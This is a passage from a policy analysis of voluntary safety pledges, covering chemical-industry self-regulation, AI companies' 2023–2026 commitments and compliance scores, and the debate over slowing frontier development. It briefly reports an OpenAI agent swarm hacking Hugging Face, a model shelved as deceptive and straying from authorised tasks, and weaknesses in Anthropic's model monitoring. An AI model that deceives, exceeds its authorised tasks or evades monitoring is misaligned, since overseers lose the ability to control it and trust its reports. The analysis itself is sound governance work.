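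King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, examined whether members cut pollution faster than other chemical firms. American factories above a certain size must report their toxic emissions to the Environmental Protection Agency, so the researchers had evidence from outside the programme. They studied 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and type of production. The number of participating firms rose from 130 in 1990 to 160 in 1996.

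Firms with worse emissions for their size and sector were more likely to join. King and Lenox expected this if membership gave poor performers some cover, though such firms also had the most to learn from the programme. After joining, members improved more slowly than non-members. The estimated difference was −0.045 a year on the researchers' scale, about a tenth of the typical variation in firms' annual changes, and was statistically significant. When King and Lenox added controls for fixed differences between firms, the estimate was still negative but no longer significant.

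King and Lenox's study gives only weak support to the claim that Responsible Care made its members worse, but stronger evidence that the programme did not make them improve faster than their competitors. Members improved no faster after 1990 than before, while non-members sped up. A company could still have claimed that self-regulation was working by pointing to toxicity-weighted emissions across the industry, which fell by nearly half over the period. King and Lenox also acknowledge that members might have reported their emissions more fully, and that the programme could have helped with matters the study did not measure, such as worker accidents.

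Lack of information only partly explains why the programme did not do more, since emissions data were public. Under the codes, a firm had to work on reducing waste but could choose how much, so a high emissions figure did not count as a breach. A member could therefore do very little and keep its standing in the association, while others bore most of the damage to the industry's name.

King and Lenox contrast this with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body set up by American nuclear companies. It was backed by a government regulator and had twice given that regulator its own assessment of a plant. In one case, the regulator ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation may need "informed outsiders" who can both examine a company and penalize it.

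The chemical industry moved in that direction. An industry representative quoted in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) said it had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification. King later wrote in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that successful schemes often use third parties to check compliance, and that effective ones rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation to discipline members.

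### A model of safety pledges in an AI race

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) reaches a more optimistic conclusion about pledges. It models a race between two developers. In each round, each developer either takes safety precautions, which cost money and slow it down, or skips them. The first to finish wins a large prize, and the two share it if they tie. A winner that skipped precautions may suffer a disaster and lose everything it gained.

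The outcome depends on the risk of disaster and on how much speed a developer gains by skipping precautions. Suppose that skipping them makes development 1.5 times as fast. If the risk of disaster is above about 78 per cent, developers choose safety without any pledge. Between about 33 and 78 per cent, developers as a group would be better off if all took precautions, but competition pushes them to skip them. Below about 33 per cent, skipping precautions is better for the group in the model.

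That last result depends on who is in the group. The payoffs include the developers' own gains and losses, but not harm to anyone else. A one-in-three chance of disaster might be a reasonable gamble for two companies that could lose only the prize, but the public would see it very differently if the disaster affected them too.

Han and colleagues then let the developers make a pledge before the race. The pledge takes effect only if both make it. A developer can decline and take risks without penalty, or it can pledge and then cheat. The most important strategy in the model is to pledge, act safely if the other developer pledges too, skip precautions if it doesn't, and punish a partner that cheats.

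Punishment means slowing the cheat down. In the main examples, the cheat's speed falls from 1.5 to 0.5, half the speed of a safe developer. The punisher's speed also falls, by 0.3 in the favourable case and by 1 in the unfavourable one. In the model, a population of 100 developers then imitate whichever strategies do best.

In the middle range of risk, allowing developers to pledge reduced unsafe conduct more than punishment alone did. In the lower part of that range, the most common type of developer made a pledge and punished those that broke theirs. When punishing slowed the punisher as much as the punished, some pledge-breakers survived. Han and colleagues conclude that participants need an effective way to punish violators. Results were similar when an outside institution did the punishing, though smaller penalties worked less well.

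Signing these pledges is voluntary, but they are binding afterwards, and Han and colleagues suggest that legal contracts could enforce them. An ordinary voluntary commitment is much weaker. Their model also leaves out how one company would slow down another, although they mention damage to a cheat's public reputation as one possibility.

The model also assumes that a developer always knows whether its partner acted safely in the previous round, so q is always 1 in the notation of the worked example. Its results therefore apply to pledges whose verification problem is already solved.

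## What AI companies promised and what they did, 2023–2025

Seven AI companies made safety promises at the White House in July 2023, and sixteen made more detailed ones at a summit in Seoul ten months later. Like the states that signed the 1864 Convention, the companies put their names to published texts, so nobody has to infer their consent from their conduct. Neither text provided for anyone to check whether the companies kept their promises.

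### The White House commitments

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were the first to sign the White House's voluntary AI commitments, in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024. OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* contains the full text.

The companies made eight commitments. They promised to attack their own models in search of dangerous behaviour, a practice called red-teaming, with help from outside experts. They would share information about risks with governments and one another. They would protect their unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that a thief could use to run a model. They would reward outsiders who reported flaws, and mark AI-generated audio and images so that people could recognise them. They would publish reports on what their models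 could and could not safely do. More broadly, they promised to research risks to society and to build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

The text contains no deadlines. The companies said they intended the promises to last until regulations covered substantially the same issues. When a second group of companies joined, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described the promises as steps companies could take while the administration worked on regulation.

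Where the July text mentions particular models, it covers only those "more powerful than the current industry frontier", and it lists GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the models a new one must surpass. A company could therefore release a model slightly less powerful than the leading one without those commitments applying to it. In September the White House changed the threshold to models more powerful than the company's own best.

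Only the promise of public reports would regularly give outsiders something to examine. Companies agreed to publish a report for each significant new release within scope, covering safety evaluations, serious limitations and the results of adversarial testing. But each company would write its own reports, and could leave out findings about dangerous capabilities that it thought irresponsible to publish. The text set no deadline for publishing a report after a release, and nobody had the job of reviewing it.

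### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine of them had already joined the White House commitments in the first two rounds: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The newcomers were G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, Mistral from France, Zhipu from China, and Elon Musk's xAI.

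*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (reproduced by AGORA, 2024) committed each company to publishing a safety framework, a policy on which model capabilities call for which safeguards, by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to define thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable, and explain how the company would stay below them and what it would do if a model reached one. In the extreme case, companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

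That last promise could be very expensive to keep, unlike most of what the 1864 Convention required of armies. A few companies already had policies of this kind. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes how they work in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The developer tests a model during training, before release and afterwards, trying to draw out everything the model can do, and halts if its safeguards are too weak for the capabilities it finds.

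The provisions on verification are weak. Companies must be open about how they carry out the commitments, unless disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit. They should share more detail with governments or other trusted bodies "as appropriate". They must also explain how, "if at all", outsiders help assess whether they follow their own frameworks, so a company that involved no outsiders could comply by stating that it had not. The commitments also state that it should be possible to assess whether a threshold has been breached, but they don't specify who should make the assessment.

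There was already some reason to doubt that companies would allow outside scrutiny voluntarily. At the earlier Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, four leading developers had agreed to let outsiders test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites an April 2024 Politico report that three of the four had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute the agreed access.

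### How well companies kept the White House promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025), the fullest study of those commitments, scored all sixteen signatories on what they had disclosed by the end of 2024. It broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and gave a company a point for each indicator that the company's own public documents showed it had met. Leaks, press reports and outside analyses did not count. For indicators about a particular model, the researchers assessed the company's flagship.

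Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, about three-quarters, and settled the rest with their co-authors. Many of the disagreements came from the vague wording of the commitments.

The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI did best with 83 per cent, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77) and Microsoft (73). Apple came last with 13 per cent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Average scores varied more between commitments than between companies.

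| White House commitment | Average score, 16 companies |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Information sharing | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Addressing society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Model weight security | 23% (17% in the study's abstract) |

The two figures for weight security differ because the abstract lists Palantir among eleven companies that scored zero, while the detailed score table gives it full marks. At most six companies published any qualifying evidence that they were protecting their weights as they had promised.

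The high score for marking AI content is also misleading, because half of the companies made no audio or image models and so met the commitment automatically. The other eight averaged 84 per cent, which is still higher than on any other commitment.

Some of the results resemble the record of 1870, when armies kept the rules that burdened them least. All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, which also serves as advertising. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arranged to share non-public information with the US government, through agreements that gave its AI Safety Institute access to their models.

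Weight security does not fit this explanation. Companies have a strong commercial reason to stop competitors from stealing their models, so this should have been one of the easier promises to keep. But they also have good reason not to describe their defences in public, so the very low score probably reflects limited disclosure more than weak security.

A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence, which does not prove a breach. This is the study's main limit, and they acknowledge it. Apart from the reports on new models, the companies had not promised to publish proof of what they were doing.

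A point doesn't prove full compliance either. Meta earned one for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse. Companies could also overstate their compliance. Salesforce cited its rewards for people who find security flaws, but got no point because it did not specify that the programme covered its AI systems.

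The scores also cannot show whether the promises changed what companies did. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69 per cent and the September group averaged 45 per cent. Both groups had more than fifteen months to publish evidence, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the July group scored higher because its business practices already fitted the commitments better. Studies of treaties have the same selection problem.

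### Missing reports

A score of zero comes closest to showing a breach when it is for public reporting, because the companies had promised to publish. Only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI earned the point for reporting safety evaluations. Some of the others can point to the promise's narrow scope. The July 2023 version covered only models ahead of the whole industry, and Inflection, which signed it, could probably answer that it never released one. The companies that signed in September have less of an excuse, because by then the wording covered any model that beat the company's own previous best.

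In 2025 three companies released models without a separate safety report at launch. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model at the time, in March, and published its model card, the usual form of safety report, about three weeks later. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a separate safety report, saying that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its model card in August. xAI had never signed the White House commitments, but at Seoul it had committed to reporting its models' capabilities and limitations.

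None of these is a clear breach. The texts set no time limit for a report, and OpenAI's explanation was plausible because it already had stronger models. Google's delay broke no specific wording, but it is the hardest to defend because people were using a leading model for weeks before they could read how Google had tested it.

### The Paris deadline

The Seoul promise was easier to check because it required a framework by February 2025. Peter Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, reported from Paris as the deadline arrived that Amazon, G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI had new frameworks, Google DeepMind had updated its own, and OpenAI had published a progress report. Anthropic already had a policy. At least eight of the sixteen companies had a framework, policy or progress report, although xAI's framework was a draft that it did not finalise until August.

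Nine days after the deadline, The Midas Project, a watchdog group, applied a stricter standard and announced that ten of the sixteen companies had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise (*New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*, Journal of Cyber Policy, 2025). The ten included Meta and xAI, which had both published documents, because the group also judged the contents. It gave six companies an F. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-.

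More companies have signed since the Seoul summit, including some in February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). In December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* covered twenty signatories, twelve of which had published frameworks.

| Position in December 2025 | Original signatories | Later signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Published a framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
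| Published something narrower | IBM, Samsung | None |
| Published no framework | Inflection, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | 01.AI, MiniMax |

IBM had summarised its existing practices but had no framework for severe risks, and Samsung's document covered only AI that runs on its devices. Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no framework in June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI.

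The companies' published frameworks did not promise much. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria. The median score was about 18 per cent, and a company that adopted all the best practices found among them would score 54 per cent. The low scores partly reflect demanding criteria. The paper's more serious finding is that the wording is often too vague to tell whether a company has kept its commitments. The codes of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme were similarly loose.

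### Scores from 2026

The closest newer scores come from a later edition of the same Future of Life Institute index, which used evidence up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators. The index covers much more than the promises of 2023 and 2024, including how models perform on safety tests and how companies treat whistleblowers, so its scores can't be compared directly with those of Wang and colleagues. They can be compared roughly with those in the *AI Safety Index* (2025). The overall scores below are on a scale from 0 to 4.3.

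| Company | Signed at Seoul | July 2025 | July 2026 | Safety framework grade, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 2.64 | 2.66 | B- |
| OpenAI | Yes | 2.10 | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes (as Google) | 1.76 | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | Yes | 1.06 | 1.32 | C- |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Yes | 0.62 | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | Not graded | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | Yes | 1.23 | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | No | 0.37 | 0.47 | F |
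| Mistral | Yes | Not graded | 0.33 | F |

Of the seven companies scored in both editions, six improved slightly, while xAI's score fell by almost half. The small changes mean little because the institute had added indicators and a new reviewer. Z.ai, which signed at Seoul, scored almost the same as Alibaba, which did not, and Mistral, another signatory, scored below DeepSeek, a non-signatory. The sample is too small to show whether signing had an effect, but a signature alone is evidently a poor guide to what a company does.

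The institute could not verify companies' official reports, so it had to assume they were true. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long called for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies whose models anyone can download, because their customers can add the safety controls they need. That may be a fair complaint about some of the indicators, but it doesn't explain why Mistral has not published the document it promised in 2024. The Seoul text makes no exception for downloadable models, and Meta, which had also released such models, met the deadline.

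### The case for voluntary pledges

Wildeford argues that pledges let governments see how a rule works before they make it law. Regulators don't yet understand many of AI's risks, and the methods for controlling them are new, so a law written too early might require the wrong things. He points to American environmental reviews, which were meant to protect nature but have delayed clean energy projects for years. In aviation, by contrast, airlines adopted safety practices through their trade associations, and regulators later built on the ones that worked.

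Pledges can also have legal effects before any new law passes. When a court decides whether a company was negligent, it often looks at what similar companies do. If most developers test their models for help with biological weapons, a developer that skips the test and causes harm will find it harder to argue that it took reasonable care. A public promise also gives critics something specific to hold a company to. Wildeford adds that this pressure works only if governments and the public pay attention.

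When the first companies signed, Paul Scharre similarly called the promises "a valuable first step" that had to lead to binding rules. His remarks appear in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), a collection of comments from CNAS, a Washington think tank.

California and New York have passed laws that require developers to report critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that legislation has started to use the companies' frameworks. The Future of Life Institute links the fuller frameworks of 2026 to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and Europe. If that is right, the pledges helped shape the laws, and companies then produced fuller frameworks under those laws than they had under the pledges alone.

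### The case against them

Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can make a company appear to be taking significant action when it has changed nothing. The industry's promise to share information shows how this could happen. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, announced in February 2026 that its members had "successfully shared" the kinds of information covered by an agreement between them. As the Future of Life Institute points out, the Forum did not disclose which firms had shared anything or what kinds of incident were involved. The statement may well be true, but outsiders cannot tell from it whether the exchange of warnings was substantial or token.

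False assurance does harm if it leads a government to delay a law or a customer to trust a model too much. It is hard to show that these pledges caused either. Governments did legislate, and many people who praised the pledges also called for regulation.

Wildeford himself raises two further objections. Aviation had decades to turn its practices into law, whereas AI systems can go from guessing at random to outperforming people on a task in two or three years. Older industries could also learn from disasters. The 1911 collapse of the Austin Dam in Pennsylvania killed 78 people and led to the state's first dam safety law, but an AI failure could be so large that nobody would have the chance to write new rules afterward.

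The strongest argument for pledges is that they test which rules are practical, but this works only if lawmakers can see the results. If a company promises to guard its model weights and never shows how, lawmakers learn nothing about which security rules are practical. On the evidence up to the end of 2024, the White House commitments were a fairly good test of public reporting but a poor test of almost everything companies did out of public view.

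### Whether companies responded to one another

Neither the White House text nor the Seoul text has a reciprocity clause, which would have let a company stop keeping its promises because a rival had stopped or because a competitor such as DeepSeek had never signed. If reciprocity affected how companies behaved, it did so outside the terms of their promises, as it had for the states that joined the 1864 Convention.

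The nearest example from these years came in early 2025, when Google withdrew its promise not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. It had made the promise in 2018, after employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme. Wildeford recounts that Google cited competition and a complex geopolitical landscape when it withdrew. Google was therefore responding partly to what others were doing, but it pointed to competition in general and did not accuse a rival of breaking a similar promise.

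The Future of Life Institute finds that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also reversed earlier bans on military uses between 2024 and 2026, though Anthropic kept limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The companies may have been following one another, or they may equally have been responding to the US government, which wanted to buy AI from all of them.

The evidence that companies kept promises because their rivals did is weak. Several companies published frameworks within days of one another in February 2025, but they all had the same deadline. In the study of the White House commitments, members of the Frontier Model Forum scored an average of 74 per cent, against 41 per cent for other signatories. The forum may have helped by spreading good practice, but its members are also among the largest developers, with more staff to write policies and more press attention, which could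 also explain the gap.

The missed deadline is a better test, because everyone could see that Mistral and Zhipu had broken their promise to publish. There is no sign that any of the companies with frameworks withdrew one in response. This looks more like Prussia's conduct in 1866 than the collapse of prisoner releases in 1870. But publishing a document takes a large company very little effort, and a framework from Mistral would not have changed what OpenAI or Google had to fear from each other. Some companies have since made their more demanding promises, such as pausing development, depend on what competitors do.

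There seems to be no documented case from 2023 to 2025 in which a company relaxed a safety pledge because a particular rival had broken one, or kept a pledge because a rival had. Companies rarely explain such decisions, so this is weak evidence about their motives. Companies would also have struggled to respond to most breaches because they could not have identified them. Wang and colleagues reviewed hundreds of documents and often could not tell whether a company had broken a promise or had kept it without reporting it. A rival may hear more through gossip and newly hired staff, but it would still be acting on rumour, much as France and Germany did in 1870.

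## Promises that depend on rivals, and outside reviews, 2025–2026

The pledges of 2023 and 2024 applied to each company regardless of what its competitors did. But by early 2026, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had all published safety frameworks with wording that lets them weaken their own requirements in response to a competitor's conduct.

### Clauses about competitors

OpenAI's clause is in its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, which sets the safeguards a model needs once it reaches a "High" or "Critical" level of dangerous capability. If another frontier developer releases a system at that level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. Before doing so, it must confirm that the release has changed the risk and judge that the adjustment adds little to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards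 stronger than the rival's.

The argument for the clause is about marginal risk, the harm one more model adds to what is already possible. If anyone can get help with a biological weapon from a competitor's model, OpenAI prevents less harm by refusing the same request. But a second careless model still gives an attacker another chance. OpenAI also decides for itself whether it has met the conditions, much as the Additional Articles of 1868 made the accuser the only judge.

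Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025 is broader because it does not require a dangerous release to happen first. It states that the measures will protect society only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection, and that Google's adoption of them may depend on whether others adopt them. Read literally, this could allow Google to cite Mistral's failure to publish any framework as a reason not to adopt the measures. The wording resembles the general participation clause of 1906, under which one outsider could release every belligerent, although that release was automatic and Google's would be optional.

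Anthropic moved furthest from its original position. Its first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in 2023, committed it to pause training more powerful models whenever its safety measures had not kept up, with no exception for competition. A 2024 revision allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the risk and press the US government to regulate.

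Version 3 of Anthropic's policy, published in February 2026, dropped the promise to pause development even if rivals continued. Anthropic reasoned that if careful developers stop while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it puts the more demanding safeguards in the second group. Anthropic now expects to delay development if it believes that it is leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. In place of the earlier promise, the policy commits Anthropic to publish regular risk reports and get outside reviews of some of them, which is less demanding than pausing alone.

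The clauses need different evidence. Outsiders can test a released model, so OpenAI could probably show that a rival's safeguards were weak. Anthropic would have to estimate how far ahead it was of its competitors' unreleased models, and it could easily get this wrong.

The clauses protect a company from falling behind, but unlike reprisals, which are meant to make a violator stop, they give its rivals only a weak reason to adopt safeguards. If OpenAI relaxed a safeguard because a competitor had none, the competitor would lose little, and the people exposed to both models would bear most of the harm.

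### The statements of September 2026

On 12 September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive called for the industry to slow down (Amodei, 2026). AI systems had begun to do much of the work of building their successors (recursive self-improvement), and he feared that the technology would advance faster than people's ability to understand and control it. He was also alarmed by an incident that summer in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He thought that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults might be able to take over much of the internet.

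By "pacing" Amodei did not mean a halt to training. He meant that companies should take enough time to make each model safe, and that outside evaluators should confirm they had. He proposed three steps, and attached different conditions to them:

1. Each company gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this at once, whatever others did.
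2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. This requires the other companies, and some of it needs government support because it is legally difficult.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic therefore moved first on openness without any assurance from its rivals, as Prussia had in 1866 on sparing enemy doctors. But it made slowing down depend on others. Even if American companies agreed to slow down together, Amodei did not want them to slow by more than their lead over China.

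The other leading companies answered within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Elon Musk, who had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote that "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought the direction was right but the details were unsettled. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need to pace the frontier, and according to an interview released the same day, OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Altman also went further than Musk or Hassabis by promising to give evaluators the same kind of access, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The article reports that he did not think OpenAI had to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before acting on safety.

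| Company | What its leader offered | Condition | What had followed by December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Access for outside evaluators, and a slower pace | None for access; agreement with rivals, and some government help, for the pace | Evaluators started work in October; limits on pace were still a proposal |
| OpenAI | Support for pacing, access for evaluators, no share sale in 2026 | No need to wait for a law | Signed the White House accord; shelved one model and released a later one |
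| xAI | Support for pacing | None stated | Signed the White House accord |
| Google DeepMind | Support for the direction of the plan | Details still to work out | Google signed the White House accord |

In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Martin describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other will not take advantage. Both were preparing to sell shares at valuations above a trillion dollars, and AI stocks fell in the week after the essay. Martin's reading explains why the offers split as they did, since a company that lets evaluators in gives up some staff time and secrecy, while one that slows down could lose the market.

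Sceptics suspected a different motive. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and wrote that otherwise "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questioned whether the industry should police itself, and noted that Anthropic was winning the race its chief executive wanted to slow. If every company accepts the same limit, the leader tends to stay ahead. That is a reason for someone other than the leader to set the limit, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong.

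### What the companies did next

The White House accord followed on 29 September. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes its demand for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety. Six companies had now endorsed, at least in general terms, the step Anthropic had taken alone, but the accord did not commit any of them to a slower pace.

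OpenAI made the biggest sacrifice of the month. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), reported on 28 September that the company had dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

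OpenAI's stated reason for not releasing GPT-6.1 concerned its own model and standards, and it did not make the decision depend on Anthropic or Google holding back too. This is therefore better evidence of a company keeping an expensive promise by itself than anything from 2023 to 2025. There are two reasons for caution. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the gap was short. And although anyone could see that GPT-6.1 had not appeared, an outsider could not tell from its absence that safety was the reason, because a deceptive model that strays from its tasks is also a poor product.

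By November Amodei was still asking for the slower pace itself. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed a law that would require companies to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. It would also limit how fast AI systems could build their own successors, and slow the most advanced development more generally. He described Anthropic's own measures as first steps towards following such a law voluntarily, which the company hoped to formalise later. He rejected a stop or a pause as infeasible and undesirable.

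The same essay gives a theory of why companies copy one another's good conduct that does not depend on reciprocity. Amodei asks people who accept jobs at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice persuaded them. Once a few candidates have done so, he writes, the other companies become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect. If he is right, a company can gain by moving first, even when its rivals have promised nothing. But his evidence is his own recruiting experience, and the mechanism works only for practices that job candidates can learn about. It also seems more likely to persuade companies to add an evaluator than to give up months of progress.

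### Scott Alexander and Geoffrey Irving on pausing alone

That autumn, people who agreed that the race was dangerous began to argue about whether a careful company should stop. The writer Scott Alexander attacked the idea in his essay *Against SURA*. SURA stands for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the definition, under which safety-minded companies must stop even if they expect the race to continue without them. Under the same definition, their employees should quit, and countries should ban or heavily restrict AI progress at home whatever other countries do.

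Alexander prefers a negotiated global pause, which he calls Plan A. He thinks it probably won't happen, so he wants to keep a fallback, Plan C, in which careful companies stay ahead and use their lead to make powerful systems safe before others build them. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Alexander's main objection to SURA is that it gives up Plan C to improve the odds of Plan A. If the careful companies stop and the others don't, careless companies will be the ones to build powerful systems. He also doubts that SURA makes a global pause more likely.

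Mowshowitz accepts that preparing for both outcomes makes sense for the world, but denies that it therefore makes sense for each person or company. He expects reasonable forms of SURA to help even the fallback on balance. Vitalik Buterin, in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), objects to the fallback itself. He argues that Plan C is in practice the same policy as openly seeking dominance, because in both cases a group that believes in its own good intentions speeds up to get there first.

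Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, defended a narrower kind of pause in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026). He thinks Alexander attacked the weakest version of the idea. In Irving's version, one company announces that it has stopped its largest training runs, and perhaps its smaller research on capabilities too. It moves the staff to safety research and products instead of dismissing them. If others do not pause in response, the company resumes training.

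Irving's most useful point is that a conditional pause, in which a company stops only if its rivals do, requires the company to judge whether they have stopped. It would have to rely on ambiguous evidence that depends on guesses about their strategy, and Irving doubts that companies tend to act on such evidence. A company that pauses alone can define the pause in terms of its own teams and projects, and it knows whether it has complied. Irving was replying to Alexander, who had treated a conditional pause as easier to obtain than a unilateral one because it seems to require less.

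France and Germany had the same difficulty in 1870. A rival might announce a pause and continue under another name, or cancel a training run for lack of chips and describe that as restraint. A company that wanted to keep going could always find a reason to conclude that the condition had not been met.

The ambiguity returns in Irving's plan, because the company must eventually judge whether others have responded. But since the company stops first, a wrong judgement ends a pause that has already happened, whereas under a conditional promise it means that no pause begins. If every company waits for proof about the others, all of them keep training. Axelrod's tit for tat likewise cooperated in the first round, without any information about its opponent.

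A company's lead limits how long it could pause while waiting for a response. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, argues that Anthropic will probably end up with less than a month of lead to use for a pause. If that is roughly right, a unilateral pause would have to produce a response within weeks, or the company would lose its position. This also weakens Alexander's fallback, which depends on the careful company having time to spare.

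Alexander and Irving disagree less than the titles of their essays suggest. In a later reply to Buterin, quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), Alexander ranks a mutual pause that includes governments first, and a pause negotiated among the most safety-minded companies second. He accepts that the companies might fail to agree. Irving's proposal could be a way to start such an agreement. He and Alexander disagree mainly about whether one company should take the risk before the others have committed.

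### METR's reviews of Anthropic

A conditional promise would be easier to keep if outsiders could establish what each company was doing. Evidence from 2026 shows that they can find out a good deal, but the company largely sets the terms.

Anthropic published its second risk report in August, covering February to July. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, notes that the company had raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Misalignment here means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic wrote the 186-page report itself. Amodei conceded the problem with this in his September essay, writing that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", a line that Ball (2026) singles out in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*.

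METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal version of the report. The reviewers called their work relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication and to redact any part of the text but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions after hearing its comments.

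The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low as of July. They thought so mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one, and gave much less credit to the company's safeguards or training. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. If they are right, the case for low risk will weaken as the models become more capable.

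The internal report contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. These led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that the company's monitoring of its models, an important safeguard, was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had a good reason to omit them, since an account of how monitoring fails could help people evade it. But readers of the public version could not have known whether the missing examples would make the monitoring look stronger or weaker.

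Anthropic controlled all the evidence, so strictly speaking this was not verification. The reviewers could check whether the company's argument was coherent and whether the public version fairly represented the private one, but they could not look for anything the internal report had left out.

#### Closer access

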